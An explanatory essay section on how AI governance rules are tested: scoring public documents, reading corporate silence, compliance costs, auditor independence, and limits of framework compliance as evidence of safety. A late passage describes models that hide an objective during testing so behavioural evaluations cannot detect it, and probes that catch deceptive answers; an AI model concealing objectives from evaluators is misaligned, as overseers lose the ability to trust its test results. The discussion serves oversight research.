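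Vague wording made the scoring harder. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for its partnership with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another scorer could reasonably have withheld it. Two researchers separately made the same 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 76% of them. If each awarded a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on half by chance, so kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be about 0.51. Stanford's scorers reached 0.74 on the draft AI Act. The two rubrics differ, so these figures don't cleanly compare the texts, but Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement.

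Testers can often narrow down the cause of a zero without inside access. They can check whether the requirement applies to the company's products and whether two readers independently interpret it the same way. They can then look for anyone who has already done what it requires. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matches the safety measures in a draft of the EU code to passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies. It presents these passages as precedents, not as evidence that any company complies. If a precedent exists, the company probably either doesn't follow the practice or hasn't disclosed it, and the tester has to ask the company which is true.

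### Missing practice or missing knowledge

In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in frontier AI risk management into three kinds. Some exist because scientists haven't agreed on a method, and others because frontier AI conflicts with established risk management. The rest are failures to implement what people already agree on.

A score of zero reflects a scientific problem when no method exists, and an implementation failure when a known practice is ignored. Requirements that are unclear or don't fit often come from a conflict with older risk management, such as a standard that assumes each system has one intended use. The survey doesn't cover undisclosed practices because Ziosi and colleagues left out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. A company can also manage a risk well without disclosing how.

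The survey suggests that some gaps can't easily be blamed on immature science. Of the ten open problems it lists under risk planning, five are conflicts with established risk management, five are failures of implementation, and none comes from a lack of scientific consensus. Scientific disagreement matters more in model testing, where it accounts for two of the three problems listed: how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, and how to infer real-world effects from the results.

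SaferAI distinguishes more simply between an "adoption problem" in governance, where companies could copy older industries, and a possible "innovation problem" in risk analysis. Ziosi and colleagues also have a category for conflicts, where the standard itself may have to change. They want standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public to help connect AI risk criteria to harm. A low score for risk tolerance is therefore partly a problem for the people who write the standards.

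### How much silence tells an observer

Scorers usually give a developer zero when they find no evidence of a practice, but the chance that the developer follows it anyway depends on how many developers follow the practice and how many of those disclose it. Suppose 50 of 100 developers follow a practice and 30 of those 50 disclose it. That leaves 20 who follow it silently and 50 who don't follow it, so the probability that a silent developer follows the practice is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29%.

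More generally, let *p* be the share of developers who follow the practice and *d* the share of those who disclose it. If nobody falsely claims to follow it, the probability that a silent developer does so is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Share of followers who disclose | Chance that a silent developer follows the practice, if half of all developers do | The same chance, if 90% of all developers do |
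|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 98% | 2% | 15% |

A developer's silence about a practice is informative when almost every developer that follows the practice discloses it. If a law requires publication of a document and the penalty is serious, a developer that hasn't published it probably hasn't done the work. Silence about protection against insiders is much weaker evidence, because a careful company has good reason to keep the details private. If a practice is very common, a developer that doesn't mention it probably still follows it, even when 60% of the developers that follow it say so.

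There is some evidence of how often companies fill these gaps when asked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that new disclosures raised the average company's score by 14.2 points, to 58. Without them, the average would have been about 44, with 56 indicators unmet, so asking closed about a quarter of the gaps. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the gaps hid good practice, because companies score points for disclosure. Wan and colleagues note, for example, that several companies used their reports to clarify that they did not use human labour to create training data.

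The formula also doesn't account for companies that hide bad results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal inadequate safeguards. In another invented group of 100 developers, half have safeguards that withstand attack. If 80% of these publish their test results and only 10% of the others do, 10 developers with strong safeguards and 45 with weak ones do not publish. A developer that does not publish then has an 18% chance of having strong safeguards, compared with 50% if both groups had published equally often.

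Readers may not be suspicious enough of this kind of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to show it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI safety reports get little feedback, because a weakness that a company hides may never come to light.

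A well-designed rule can make a lack of published findings easier to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement under which a developer could stop reviewers from publishing their findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. The public would then at least know that a review had taken place.

Companies can also fail to disclose changes to their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. Even when Zhu accepted a vague mention of the type of commitment, 30% went unmentioned. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

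Zhu used an AI system for the first round of coding and then reviewed about a third of it, so other people need to check these figures. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a company's announcement as a complete list of what it changed. California requires a company to justify a material change, and Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of every changed commitment. With that list, a scorer could update an old score without comparing two long documents line by line.

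### Which test answers which question

The entries below describe what a well-run test of each type could establish. Many of the actual tests fell short of this.

| Test | Is the rule clear? | Is it possible? | What does it cost? | Can others check it? | Does it reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring from public documents | Partly, if independent scorers compare results | Yes, where a precedent exists | No | Yes, for published evidence | No |
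| Running thresholds on models | Yes, for the wording of thresholds | Yes, for measurements but not company procedures | Only the cost of testing | Yes, if others can repeat the tests | Partly, if it tests safeguards |
| Company trials of draft rules | Yes | Yes, if participants do the work | Yes, if they record it | Only if outsiders review the work | No |
| A developer's use of its own policy | Yes | Yes, for that developer | Yes, if it publishes the figures | Not without outside review | Partly |
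| Audits with inside access | Yes | Yes, for that company | Yes, from internal records | Yes, for the auditors | Partly |
| Laws in force | Yes, through disputes and rulings | Yes, across many companies | Partly, from what companies report | Yes, for regulators with enough staff | Perhaps, after many years |

These tests work best together. Scoring from public documents takes few resources and covers many companies, so it can identify requirements that no company seems to meet. A trial or audit can then establish why. Starting with a trial or audit risks months of work on a clause that two careful readers would already have found ambiguous.

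Expert judgement can fill some gaps sooner. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. That is useful to someone drafting a rule, but it is only a forecast of what companies could do.

Effectiveness is hardest to test because the worst harms are rare. If ten developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did so in five years would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. A rule that halved the annual risk would raise that chance to 0.995^50, or about 78%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be likely with or without the rule, and couldn't show that it had worked. Researchers have to study smaller incidents and tests of safeguards instead, and neither is certain to predict catastrophes.

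### The missing figures on cost

Few of these exercises tried to measure cost, though it is easier to measure than effectiveness. The Stanford team, Open Loop and Anthropic reported only expectations or impressions of the burden, which are of little use to a legislator choosing between two rules.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimates that the European Parliament's proposed requirements would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The estimate is based on assumptions about the work involved, not a company's accounts, and The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules.

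*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". As an experiment, it asked chatbots to act as compliance officers. For a California privacy rule on risk assessments, two of them projected 400–580 hours of work in the first year, against an official estimate of 120. The official estimate may well be too low, but the chatbots' projections aren't measurements either.

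Studies can also disagree because they count different costs. For example, a hypothetical developer spends $500 million on a model. A new rule adds $4 million in staff time and testing and $1 million for an audit, or 1% of the investment. If the work also delays the launch by 14 days, and the model would have brought in an extra $2 million a day, the company loses another $28 million. The total is then $33 million, or 6.6%. If the same checks fit into time the company had already set aside, they cause no delay and the total stays at 1%.

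A useful trial would record the hours each requirement took, who did the work, the computing power used, the outside fees, and any delay to the launch. It would leave out whatever the company would have done anyway. It should also include small companies, since a $1 million audit is 0.2% of a $500 million investment but 10% of a $10 million one. Audits could supply some of these figures, because auditors who check whether a test took place can also see how long it took.

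### Weaknesses the tests share

Testers tend to choose requirements they can check, so readers can mistake a score for a measure of compliance with the whole law. The Stanford team scored 12 of the 22 requirements it had found. If all 22 counted equally, a provider with 80% on those 12 could have anywhere from 44% to 89% overall, depending on how it did on the other ten. Publishing that range alongside the score would make this mistake less likely.

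Testers could reduce the effect of hindsight on retrospective tests by using only evidence that was available before release. They could also set their thresholds before seeing any results, which Shanghai AI Laboratory did not do for its persuasion threshold.

Several testers, including the Berkeley team, SaferAI and Anthropic, helped write the standards they applied. California will forbid part of this in audits of compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029 auditors may not evaluate their own prior work or staff an audit with anyone who was materially responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

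Academic testers could easily adopt the same rules, for instance by swapping rubrics with another team. California's auditor laws don't require developers to have an audit, but Illinois will require large developers to have one every year from January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Outside auditors will check whether these developers comply with their own frameworks, and the public will see redacted summaries.

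A sponsor's interests, such as Meta's in the Open Loop trial, can bias the questions as well as the answers. Disclosing the interest doesn't remove the bias. A sponsor helps more by publishing the full questions, assumptions and individual answers, so that critics can redo the analysis.

Once scoring becomes regular, companies also learn to write their reports to fit the scoring criteria. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the scorers scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

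Developers have to be able to read a standard, so every criterion should be published, even though secret criteria would make it harder for developers to tailor their documents to them. A better safeguard is to keep secret which claims an auditor will check against company records.

### Following a framework and being safe

Even perfect compliance may be weak evidence of safety. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the essay, but the views are the writers' own. They examined five company frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and object that these list the dangers a company can foresee, test for them and prescribe safeguards, but never estimate the total risk that remains.

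Each step can fail even when staff follow the framework exactly. The list may omit a danger nobody has thought of. Tests may miss an ability the model has, and the safeguards may stop working after release.

An example with invented numbers shows how these failures add up. A model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability on its developer's list. The tests detect the ability 90% of the time, and the safeguards then work 95% of the time. The chance that the danger gets through is 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 7.25%. An independent 2% chance of a danger that isn't on the list brings the total to about 9%. A developer could follow every step of its framework and still face a risk this large without having calculated it.

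Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic recognised the risk of highly persuasive AI in its framework but left it out of the commitments because the capability was not well enough understood. They argue that a company can justify leaving out a risk by showing that it is small, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk. They also criticise Anthropic for having standards for deployment and security but none for training. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens that criticism, because a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

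Ordinary testing also cannot verify some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during a test can produce the same results as a model without one. If 10% of models had a hidden objective and 90% of those passed the test, while every other model passed, a pass would lower the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 9%. A developer could therefore comply with a law that requires test results without establishing whether its model has a hidden objective.

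Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to examine models' internal workings. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Outside evaluators seldom have the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

The best reply is that workable rules are still necessary, even though compliance doesn't prove safety. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of total risk, the residual risk they would accept, and how they arrived at both. A company could produce a reassuring number from convenient assumptions, so outsiders would need to be able to check the reasoning. A better framework would then have to pass the same tests of clarity and checkability as the current ones.

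Rules can also produce the evidence needed to improve them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to learn while acting, and as a first step that California will have to strengthen. Scoring can also help. SaferAI argues that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to call that commitment impractical.

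This reply is persuasive as long as people can survive the mistakes they learn from. Collman and colleagues note that society tolerated mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt, and that the harm was terrible but limited. They believe that frontier AI could cause human extinction, and that studying today's models reveals little about the behavior of much more capable ones. Even someone who considers extinction unlikely should hesitate to release a model with new and dangerous abilities just because its developer followed a framework written for weaker models.
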